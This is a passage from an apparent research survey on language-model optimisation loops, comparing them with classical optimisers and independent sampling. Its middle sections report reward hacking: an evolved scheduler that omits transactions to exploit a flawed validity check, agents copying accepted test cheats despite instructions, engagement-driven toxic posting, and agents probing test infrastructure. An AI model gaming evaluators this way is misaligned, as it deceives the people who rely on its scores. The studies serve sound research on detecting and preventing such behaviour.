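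Gumaan found that deleting a failed call from the context could backfire, producing 2.6 times as many exact repeats of the call and leaving task success unchanged. The models always chose their most likely output, so they made the same mistake again when the original context was restored. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, because the model still had the diagnosis but not the text it tended to copy.

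In the running-total task, showing the model only its last few turns helped considerably. This suits a task in which only the latest total matters, but a proposer may need a result from forty rounds ago. The researchers also asked models to check their earlier answers at each turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but they ran out of room in the prompt sooner than they would have without the checks, and then did worse.

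Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when they labelled the planted solutions as incorrect and warned the model against copying them. Their best remedy was to have the model first write its own high-level strategy, then keep only the steps of the wrong solution that fitted it. On a set of science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no solution in view, 16.9% with a wrong one and 43.7% with a filtered one. For this model, discarding the wrong solution would have worked slightly better than filtering it, which at least doubles the computation.

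Filtering can also make a wrong solution useful. On one mathematics set, Nemotron-32B scored 80.4% when shown no solution and 92.0% when shown a filtered wrong one, although the extra model calls may explain part of that gain. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after spotting an error. This helped when the solution shown was wrong, but made the model worse at using a correct one. An optimisation loop faces the same trade-off, because a proposer that ignores its history avoids old mistakes but loses whatever earlier rounds found.

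### Wrong solutions and lessons in memory

A fresh context does little to stop an agent from repeating a mistake it has saved. Many agents store records of finished tasks and, for each new task, add the most similar records to the prompt. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patients' health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices.

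The more a new task resembled one stored in an agent's memory, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. This is useful when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may store the new wrong solution too, which can then affect later similar tasks. The table shows how performance depended on what the agents added to their memories.

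| What the agent stored | Health records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two agents and made almost no difference to the third. Checking records before storing them helped, but how much depended on the quality of the check. All three agents improved on their starting memories when records were checked against the right answers. When a language model judged the records instead, the driving agent did worse than if it had stored nothing. Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that the agents rarely retrieved or that had served badly as examples. Combining selective storage with deletion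 beat storing everything by an average of ten percentage points.

An optimisation loop scores its candidates but usually not the lessons the agent draws. A wrong lesson can return even after it is deleted, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls *error reproduction*. The lesson shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions, and it later draws the same lesson from that record.

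In the invented image classifier example, the proposer had wrongly concluded that learning rates above 0.004 hurt accuracy. If the loop runs for ten more rounds under that lesson before the builder deletes it, all ten trials will stay at or below 0.004, and the record will have many decent scores in that range and a single bad score above it. A model asked for a new lesson would then probably write the old one again. Repeating the failed trial with the original batch size before storing the lesson would have refuted it.

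Wang and colleagues tested an agent design that keeps records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent can write guidance from the records, use it once and discard it. They tested the design on household chores, online shopping and science experiments in simulated environments, with three open models and ten rounds of memory updates. Discarding the guidance beat storing it in all four direct comparisons, by 28.0 and 12.3 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

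Raw records alone did better than stored lessons in seven of nine settings. Pruning bad lessons helped little. AutoRefine, which prunes them, did better than plain storage of lessons in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four, though it also differs from plain storage in other ways.

These results are good evidence that stored lessons did harm, but weaker evidence that they did so by reproducing errors. A lesson can also fail because it suited one task and the agent applied it to another. Wang and colleagues' only evidence for error reproduction itself is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons. Their own design doesn't completely remove the influence of earlier guidance either, since guidance that the agent has discarded can still have influenced the records it keeps.

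Fresh lessons can be wrong as well. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restored a puzzle about unscrewing bolts after an agent had failed it, and the agent wrote down what had gone wrong and what to try next. In all 24 accounts, the agent blamed the execution or a lack of observations. In 15 of them it told itself to continue or retest its earlier plan, and it never proposed a different one. The notes therefore carried the failed plan into the next attempt, even though the restart had undone the failed moves.

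### How an evaluator's flaw takes over a search

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, traced an exploit through a real benchmark. The task is to write a program that puts transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The time a schedule takes is its makespan, and the program's score is

10⁶/(1 + makespan).

Each program receives three workloads of 100 transactions. A validity check confirms that no transaction appears twice in a schedule, but not that all 100 appear. A program can therefore shorten the makespan, and raise its score, by leaving transactions out.

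Three systems for evolving programs worked on the task, all using GPT-5 mini. The table shows the best program from each.

| System | Transactions scheduled (of 300) | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve produced a program that scored about four times as high as any earlier result but was useless as a scheduler, because it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload.

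Each system had 40 independent runs of 200 rounds, and only two of AdaEvolve's runs produced this extreme exploit. One AdaEvolve run picked at random would have a 5% chance of producing it. Although the exploit is useless, it outscores every legitimate program, so keeping the highest-scoring program from a larger number of runs makes it more likely to be chosen. The chance is 15% with three runs, 44% with ten, 76% with twenty and 100% with all 40.

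The flaw also distorted the averages. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, the highest of the three systems. If the two runs that exploited the flaw each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, less than either rival's average. AdaEvolve's results stopped improving by round 40 of 200.

Counting the scheduled transactions would close this gap. Oved and colleagues left the evaluator unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repaired evaluator would have led to better schedulers or to another exploit.

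Researchers call exploiting a flawed score *reward hacking*, and they knew before these systems existed that feedback could drive it without any change to a model's weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent reads its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Its score measured engagement accurately but left out toxicity, which people also cared about, whereas the transaction scheduler's score failed to measure even the intended task.

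### Exploits that survive rejection

Repairing the evaluator and reverting to a program without the exploit may not be enough if the exploit is still in the trial history. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of planting exploits in a shared record of past submissions, which works much like a trial history. Agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

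Whether the record contained a cheat mattered more than who had made it. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, as it would in a loop with a single proposer, 72 of 84 agents still copied it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but behaviour differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

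Vaid tested several remedies:

- **Reversing the acceptance.** A line stating that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Rejecting the cheat.** An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves.
- **Warning the agents.** After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.
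- **Starting with a fresh agent.** On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the carry-over disappeared.

The set-up was harsher than most loops because code could pass only by cheating. Vaid did not try the most direct remedy, which was to repair the faulty test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that exploits also pass between agents through plans and shared memory, and can survive a step that combines candidates from several agents.

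How much this matters depends partly on how often a model cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

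Even the lowest of these rates could matter in a long search. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55%, and one might be enough to corrupt the result of a loop that keeps the highest score. This calculation is only illustrative, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not optimisation loops and some evaluators have few flaws to exploit.

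Instructions reduce cheating but don't stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to. Agents also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. Blocking one exploit therefore doesn't remove the need to watch for others, and monitoring can miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats its counts as lower bounds.

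## Comparisons with conventional optimisation algorithms

A conventional optimisation algorithm doesn't write lessons or read transcripts, so it can't copy a failed attempt or act on a false diagnosis. It also has no prior knowledge of the task. Comparing it with a language model on the same problem tests whether the model's knowledge, and whatever it learns from past trials, produces better results than a fixed numerical rule.

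### How the conventional methods choose the next point

*Random search* draws every setting independently from its allowed range. It keeps only the best result so far, which doesn't affect the next draw. A proposer that can't beat random search has gained nothing overall from its prior knowledge or its history.

The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) keeps the full list of trials and scores. It splits the list into a good group, such as the best fifth, and the rest, then estimates how common each value is in each group. Write g(x) for the density of good trials around a setting x, and b(x) for the density of the others. TPE draws a number of candidates from g and tries the one with the highest ratio

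g(x)/b(x).

Suppose learning rates near 0.003 make up 30% of the good trials and 5% of the rest, while rates near 0.01 make up 20% of both. The ratios are 6 and 1, so TPE tries a rate near 0.003.

*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings. Its state is the mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records which settings to change together. In each generation, it draws a group of candidates from this distribution, scores them, and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ones. It then updates the step size by

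σ_new = σ × exp[(c/d)(‖p‖/χ − 1)],

where p is a running record of recent moves, χ is the length p would have if the moves were random, and c and d are constants. Steps therefore grow while the mean keeps moving in one direction and shrink when successive moves cancel out. Finally, the algorithm stretches C along the directions that produced good candidates. As *Hyper-ES* (2026) notes, this works only if the candidates provide enough information for the number of dimensions. With 14 settings, C has 105 distinct entries to estimate.

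*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a language model loop, where each score changes the prompt but not how the model interprets it.

Researchers have tried to combine language models with conventional optimisers since at least 2024, when LLAMBO used a language model inside Bayesian optimisation to predict scores and suggest candidates. AgentHPO (2024) used only a language model to propose settings and refine them from past trials. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) points out that systems like AgentHPO have no calibrated estimate of their uncertainty. Adding a language model to Bayesian optimisation doesn't guarantee good estimates either. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 reproduction study in which the language model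 predicted less well than conventional statistical models.

### Nine methods on one training script

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, by Fabio Ferreira and colleagues, compares nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the team first ran each search with three random seeds.

The four conventional methods were random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Another four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, one was an agent that chose values for the same 14 settings as the conventional methods, and one was an agent that could rewrite the whole training script. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

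TPE reached an average val_bpb of 0.9768 and CMA-ES reached 0.9785 (lower is better). The code-editing agent reached 0.9814 with the open model Qwen3.5 27B and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. Within the 14 settings, the conventional methods consistently beat the language models.

Many of the failures were out-of-memory crashes, which happen when the chosen settings make the trained network too large for the GPU. LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, even in the version whose prompt included every past failure. With Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, that version crashed in 59% of trials, only slightly less than the 64% for the version whose prompt left them out. In the trials that ran, the standard deviation of each setting averaged 0.27 of its range in one version and 0.30 in the other, close to the 0.29 that uniform random draws would give.

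With the same small model, the agent limited to 14 settings had the opposite fault. It barely moved from its starting point (the average standard deviation was 0.04), which seems to be the main reason it crashed in only 16% of trials. Although it crashed least, it reached 0.9908, worse than either version of LLAMBO, so these small-model runs don't support Ferreira and colleagues' argument that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying varied settings.

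### Centaur

Centaur summarises the search for the language model, which has difficulty keeping track of it unaided. In each trial, CMA-ES draws candidate settings for the network. About 70% of the time, Centaur trains the network with those settings unchanged. The other 30% of the time, it shows the language model CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix, and the model may override the candidate. In either case, CMA-ES updates from the resulting score.

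In one example of what the language model can add, it overrode a CMA-ES proposal and set a new record for the run. CMA-ES had proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and long attention windows throughout the network. The language model rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to short windows, which use less memory. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3.

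In the same run, the model chose the settings in 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 records. Its trials set a record 7% of the time, compared with 10% for CMA-ES, so its proposals were no more likely to set one. They may still have helped by directing CMA-ES's search to better regions.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739, the best result of the study. With Qwen3.5 0.8B it reached 0.9766, which Ferreira and colleagues present as evidence that a very small model is enough to beat every conventional method. But this version led TPE by only 0.0002, and its results varied by 0.0008 between seeds. Giving the model more control worsened the results. When Qwen3.5 27B chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone, though each share of trials was tested with only two seeds.

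In May 2026 the team added seeds and two newer models. The table shows the updated averages for the main methods.

| Method | Average val_bpb |
|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9738 |
| Agent with 14 settings, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9753 |
| TPE | 0.9755 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9764 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9774 |
| Centaur, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9780 |
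| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9790 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9800 |

The best language model agents now perform about as well as TPE, with gaps far smaller than the variation between seeds. Centaur with Opus 4.6 still leads, but its advantage over TPE has a one-sided p-value of 0.055 after eight seeds, and neither newer model reproduced it. Newer models were not reliably better, and Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 at editing code. Stronger models have since replaced all of the language models tested here.

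The 24-hour limit counts only training time, so it leaves out the time and money spent on the language model. This favours the model-driven methods, but most of them still failed to beat TPE.

### Fewer trials and a better start

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, obtained a more favourable result by having Claude Opus 4.6 read training logs and analyse errors before proposing each change, instead of giving it only a list of scores. The agent stopped after two unsuccessful rounds in a row. In one task, it tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict people's income bracket. Li measured performance by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

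| Method | Evaluations | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1 | 0.9292 |
| Random search | 50 | 0.9299 |
| TPE | 50 | 0.9301 |
| CMA-ES | 50 | 0.9317 |
| Agent, greedy acceptance | about 13 | 0.9314 |
| Agent, simulated annealing | about 28 | 0.9313 |

The agent's scores are averages over three runs, and its best greedy run tied with CMA-ES. The count of 13 against 50 may overstate the agent's efficiency, because the agent stopped early while CMA-ES used a fixed budget and could have found its best settings much earlier. Li also warns that three runs are too few to detect differences smaller than about 0.005, and every gap in the table is smaller than that.

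*Simulated annealing* is an acceptance rule that sometimes keeps a worse candidate so that the search can cross a valley between two peaks. If the current score is M and the new, lower score is M′, it accepts with probability

exp[(M′ − M)/T],

where T falls as the search goes on. The rule made almost no difference here. Li's explanation is that the model's proposals all fell in one conventional region with a single peak, so there was no valley to cross. CMA-ES found good settings outside that region, with deeper trees and a much stronger pruning penalty, which no version of the agent tried.

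When the agent tuned the training of a small language model to classify the sentiment of short texts, most of the gain came in the first round. Its first accepted change raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and its second by 0.3 to 0.5. Final test accuracy averaged 92.4% after about nine training runs, compared with 92.2% for TPE after 20, a difference of about two of the 872 test examples. In an image task, the agent averaged 85.2%, slightly below random search's 85.5%, although 60% of random search's trials failed badly and none of the agent's did. These results suggest that the agent made good first guesses, but give much less evidence that it kept learning.

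A loop's good start can also come from the person who built it rather than from the model. Rodrigues and colleagues studied a loop in which a Claude Haiku model advised on settings, using eight tabular datasets with five seeds for each. The loop began with a standard configuration that reached 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation, while the first trial of random search averaged 83.7%. The loop had scored this configuration before calling the model, so the early lead is not evidence of the model's prior knowledge.

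When random search received the same starting configuration, the model led by only 0.20 percentage points after two evaluations. It had lost that lead by the fifth evaluation and was 0.37 points behind by the twelfth. Over 12 evaluations, the model's own proposals improved on the default by 0.40 points in cross-validation but not at all on held-out data.

Very short contests favour language models for a different reason. Optuna, a widely used optimisation library, starts TPE with ten random trials by default, so in a shorter contest TPE never uses its model of the scores. *VEHBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing devices that harvest energy from vibrations, gave CMA-ES six queries and a population of eight, so CMA-ES ran out of queries before its first update. Most of the frontier language models did better than CMA-ES, which had only made random draws around a starting point.

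*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) gave each method five trials on each of 30 machine-learning projects. On a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the project's reference result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 0.305, against −0.034 for random search and −0.113 for TPE. The benchmark scores the last trial, not the best one, which penalises any method that uses its last trial to explore. The gap still partly reflects the models' ability, because several small open models scored close to zero under the same rules.

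### Rewriting rules and programs

Conventional optimisers need a predefined search space, while a language model can rewrite text directly. In *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026), that ability helped a search continue after simpler methods had stopped finding acceptable changes.

ReForge uses five existing policies for choosing video quality during streaming. It keeps them fixed and lets Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the if-then rules that select among them. The score rewards high video quality and penalises stalls and abrupt changes. The search starts with five 3G datasets, then adds four new networks one at a time. A revision replaces the current rules only if it raises the average score over all networks so far by at least 0.01 and leaves no network's score more than 0.01 below its best.

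He and Liu put three other methods under the same acceptance test. The table shows the results over three repetitions.

| Method | Revisions accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12 of 40 | 1.794 |
| Evolutionary search | 7 of 32 | 1.771 |
| Network lookup | 3 of 27 | 1.761 |
| Decision tree | 3 of 27 | 1.633 |

Only the language model had a revision accepted after the last network arrived, and this happened in every repetition. Evolutionary search had none accepted at the last two arrivals, even though it simulated about 63 sets of rules each round. Its small random changes did not harm the older networks but improved results too little to pass the test.

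In one repetition, the model got past this. After the second and third arrivals, it proposed a rule for very fast connections four times. The rule helped one network, but not enough to raise the overall average by 0.01. At the last arrival, the model combined the rule with changes aimed at two other networks, and this revision passed. The model seems to have learned from its failures, since the prompt included a log of rejected revisions and the reasons for them, but He and Liu didn't test this by removing the log.

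The language model's advantage was modest and depended on which model ReForge used. With Claude Haiku, ReForge finished at 1.739, below evolutionary search. A stronger evolutionary method that could combine several changes at once might also have reduced the advantage.

Yu, Song and colleagues studied a longer search through programs in *Large Discovery Models* (2026). They ran a coding agent on autoresearch for 875 experiments, totalling about 73 hours of training, with no statistical model to guide it. From time to time the agent reviewed the whole log, wrote down what it had learned and planned the next phase.

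The agent first enlarged the network, which lowered val_bpb from about 1.069 to 1.010, until larger networks became too slow to train in five minutes. It then added a memory for short sequences of tokens that needed little computation, which lowered the score to 0.991. Next it shrank the main network so that the combined model could train for more steps, and the score fell to 0.959. The remaining 500 or so experiments were mostly local tuning and lowered the score by only another 0.003.

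The full system adds a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested program and the uncertainty of that prediction. The version used here picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement. If higher scores are better and the incumbent scores r, this is

(μ − r)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − r)/σ,

where μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty, and Φ and φ the cumulative probability and density of the normal distribution. Like the upper confidence bound, this formula favours uncertain candidates. If the incumbent scores 80, a prediction of 79 with an uncertainty of 4 has an expected improvement of 1.1, against 0.4 for a prediction of 80 with an uncertainty of 1.

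The full system reached 0.934. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent alone could write good programs but couldn't tell which experiment was worth running next. The comparison only partly supports this, because the full system also expands the set of features it searches when progress stalls, and the two searches started from different scores. Better evidence for their explanation comes from a separate test, in which the search plateaued earlier when it chose candidates by predicted score alone than when it also considered uncertainty.

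### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the search space. The token memory that helped the coding agent was not among the 14 settings in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, so TPE could not have found it. A language model helps most when the useful change is a new mechanism and least when it only has to choose numbers.

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that designs optimisation algorithms. A plain loop can discard a promising design because it fails at its default settings. When CMA-ES tuned each design before the loop evaluated it, results on three test functions improved, in the best case by many orders of magnitude.

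Prior knowledge also matters, but a language model can outperform a conventional algorithm without knowing which problem it is solving. Redko and colleagues hid the identity of each problem and gave the optimisers 50 trials. The table shows how often the language model and CMA-ES each found the better result, averaged over three models.

| Problems | Language model | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 functions with many local minima | 82 | 18 |
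| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard functions, two settings | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard functions, five settings | 13 | 35 |

The language models searched greedily, placing their next proposals near the best of the ten random points they had seen. This works when good solutions are common, because another is probably nearby, but fails when the best solution is isolated. On the physical problems, the language models explored 22% of the space on average, compared with 71% for CMA-ES.

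Whether a good first guess stays ahead depends on the number of trials. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the language model gained only 0.03 percentage points between the fifth and twelfth evaluations, while random search gained 0.76 points between the twelfth and fortieth. On a vehicle classification dataset, the model stayed near the default and scored 73.3% on held-out data, compared with 82.4% for random search.

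Whether fewer trials save money depends on what a trial costs. Suppose an evaluation costs e and each proposal from the language model costs c, while a conventional method's proposals are free. If the language model needs n evaluations and the conventional method N, the language model is cheaper when

c < (N/n − 1)e.

With Li's 13 and 50 evaluations, a proposal could take up to 2.8 times as long as an evaluation before the language model became slower overall. That limit is easy to meet when an evaluation means training a network for hours, and hard when it takes a fraction of a second. On a simulated swimming task in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, a language model did worse than a population-based method and cost 77 times as much per step. In ReForge, by contrast, the language model needed 2.6 minutes per round, while evolutionary search spent 83 minutes simulating alternatives.

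## Iteration against independent attempts at equal cost

A language model can beat CMA-ES or random search without learning anything from its trials, because it starts with knowledge that they lack. A stricter test compares the loop with a set of independent attempts by the same model, each written from the task description alone, at the same total cost. If the best of these attempts is as good as the loop's final result, the trial history, the reflections and the acceptance rule added nothing.

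### Why a rising curve proves little

Papers on optimisation loops usually plot the best score so far against the number of rounds. As the earlier probability models showed, this score rises even if the model learns nothing. Suppose that independent attempts at a task have normally distributed scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10 attempts averages about 78, the best of 100 about 83 and the best of 1,000 about 86. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, just as it would for a loop that learns for a while and then stops improving.

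An experimenter therefore needs a second curve, from independent attempts with the same model, evaluator and budget. One large pool of attempts is enough to draw it. If c of the n attempts in the pool reach a target score, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of 2,000 attempts reach the target, for example, 200 attempts have a 65% chance of reaching it.

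A fair comparison also requires giving both methods the same prompt. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined a tree search that plans workflows with GPT-4o-mini. After eight generations, the tree search had produced a correct plan for 143 tasks, compared with 133 for independent sampling. But independent sampling reached 145 with the tree search's prompt, so the advantage came from the prompt.

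### What counts as equal cost

Experimenters can match budgets by rounds, model calls, tokens, money or time. The choice matters because a loop's prompt has to include the current program and often several older ones, so a round usually uses more tokens than an independent attempt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 recorded runs with GPT-5 mini. Each program from a loop took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt took 4,000 to 6,000. Matching the two methods by number of programs therefore gave the loops about six times as much computation.

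Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for comparing methods that differ in both price and success rate. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method to repeat under a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p)/c.

Suppose an agent that tests and repairs its code solves a problem 40% of the time for $1, while a single model call solves it 10% of the time for 10 cents. Ten independent calls also cost $1, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of them solves the problem, so repeated single calls are the better use of the money.

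Dong and Shigida tested both approaches on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, spending up to $2 on each. Independent calls solved more problems than a coding agent for the same money and the same number of calls. The agent still solved fewer when its budget was split between three separate runs.

The rule assumes that recognising a correct answer takes no effort. That held here because the contest's automatic judge could check one solution after another until one passed. Extra attempts help less when the model has to choose between them itself. In the workflow-planning experiment, the tree search produced a correct plan for 153 tasks but selected a correct one for only 131.

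### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, is known for improving several published mathematical results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. The first, ShinkaEvolve, is an openly available system of the same kind, with an archive of past programs and rules for choosing which to revise. The second, independent sampling, repeatedly asked the model for a program. The third, sequential conditioned sampling, wrote programs in batches of 20, showing the model three random programs from the previous batch that had run without errors, along with their scores. It started again after ten batches. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models.

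Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two others. Sequential sampling matched it on the same two and beat it on four others. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change these counts. The results are also stronger evidence against elaborate search methods than against iteration, because sequential sampling is itself a loop, though it does not deliberately favour better programs, and it beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two.

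Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by searching over functions with four adjustable coefficients, and all three methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the functions to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. People had designed the new formulation, and none of the searches could have changed it.

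Hints in the prompt can also make a search look better than it is, so a comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes expert advice, such as using circles of different sizes and placing some at the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect precisely. The same advice made both simpler methods slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

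In another test, each method designed a scaffold, a series of model calls for solving questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The methods selected designs using the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues tested the selected designs on the 2025 questions. Every search chose a design that did worse on the 2025 questions than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scores were so noisy that the searches mostly selected lucky designs. In a more careful evaluation, a ShinkaEvolve design had a 49% chance of beating one from independent sampling. When the most promising designs from independent sampling were retested before the final choice, the chosen design was about as good as a majority vote of ten.

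In ten Kaggle competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a loop built for such competitions, in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six. The programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues let both sampling methods use error messages to debug their code. The independent attempts therefore also included some iteration.

### Five attempts at each command-line task

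Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software or recovering a damaged database. Every method had five attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs per model.

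| Method | What changes between attempts | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | Nothing | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | One harness shared by all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | A separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

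In the runs without unit tests, where the agent had no outside evidence of whether an attempt had worked, parallel sampling beat sequential refinement with all three models. In parallel sampling, the model made five independent attempts and chose which one to submit. Doubling the attempts to ten with Claude Opus 4.6 did not help either method. These results fit the earlier experiments on models reviewing their own reasoning, where revising without outside evidence often did little good.

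In the other runs, the agent learned after each attempt whether it had passed the tests. Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of the five attempts. On this measure, sequential refinement beat parallel sampling by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. That is only three to six tasks, but sequential refinement was ahead with every model. With ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 93.1% of tasks, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling.

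Wang and colleagues define pass@1 as the average success rate of the individual attempts, so parallel sampling should score about the same as a single attempt, 67.6%. Its reported pass@1 is 82.0%, the same as its pass@5, so it seems to count only the attempt that the tests selected. Sequential refinement's pass@1 is well below its pass@5, probably because it averages in the early failures. If so, parallel sampling's lead on pass@1 comes from the scoring, and pass@5 is the fairer comparison.

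Revising the harness was a poor use of the budget on these tasks. Wang and colleagues also evolved a shared harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. It solved 63.2% of them, the same share as the original harness. In harness scaling, many of the edits recorded fixes for a single task, such as which version of a program to install.

The same approach worked much better in games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and scores higher if it uses few actions compared with a human. Over 25 games with up to 2,000 actions each, letting the agent rewrite its harness raised the average score by about 80% for both models tested, from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

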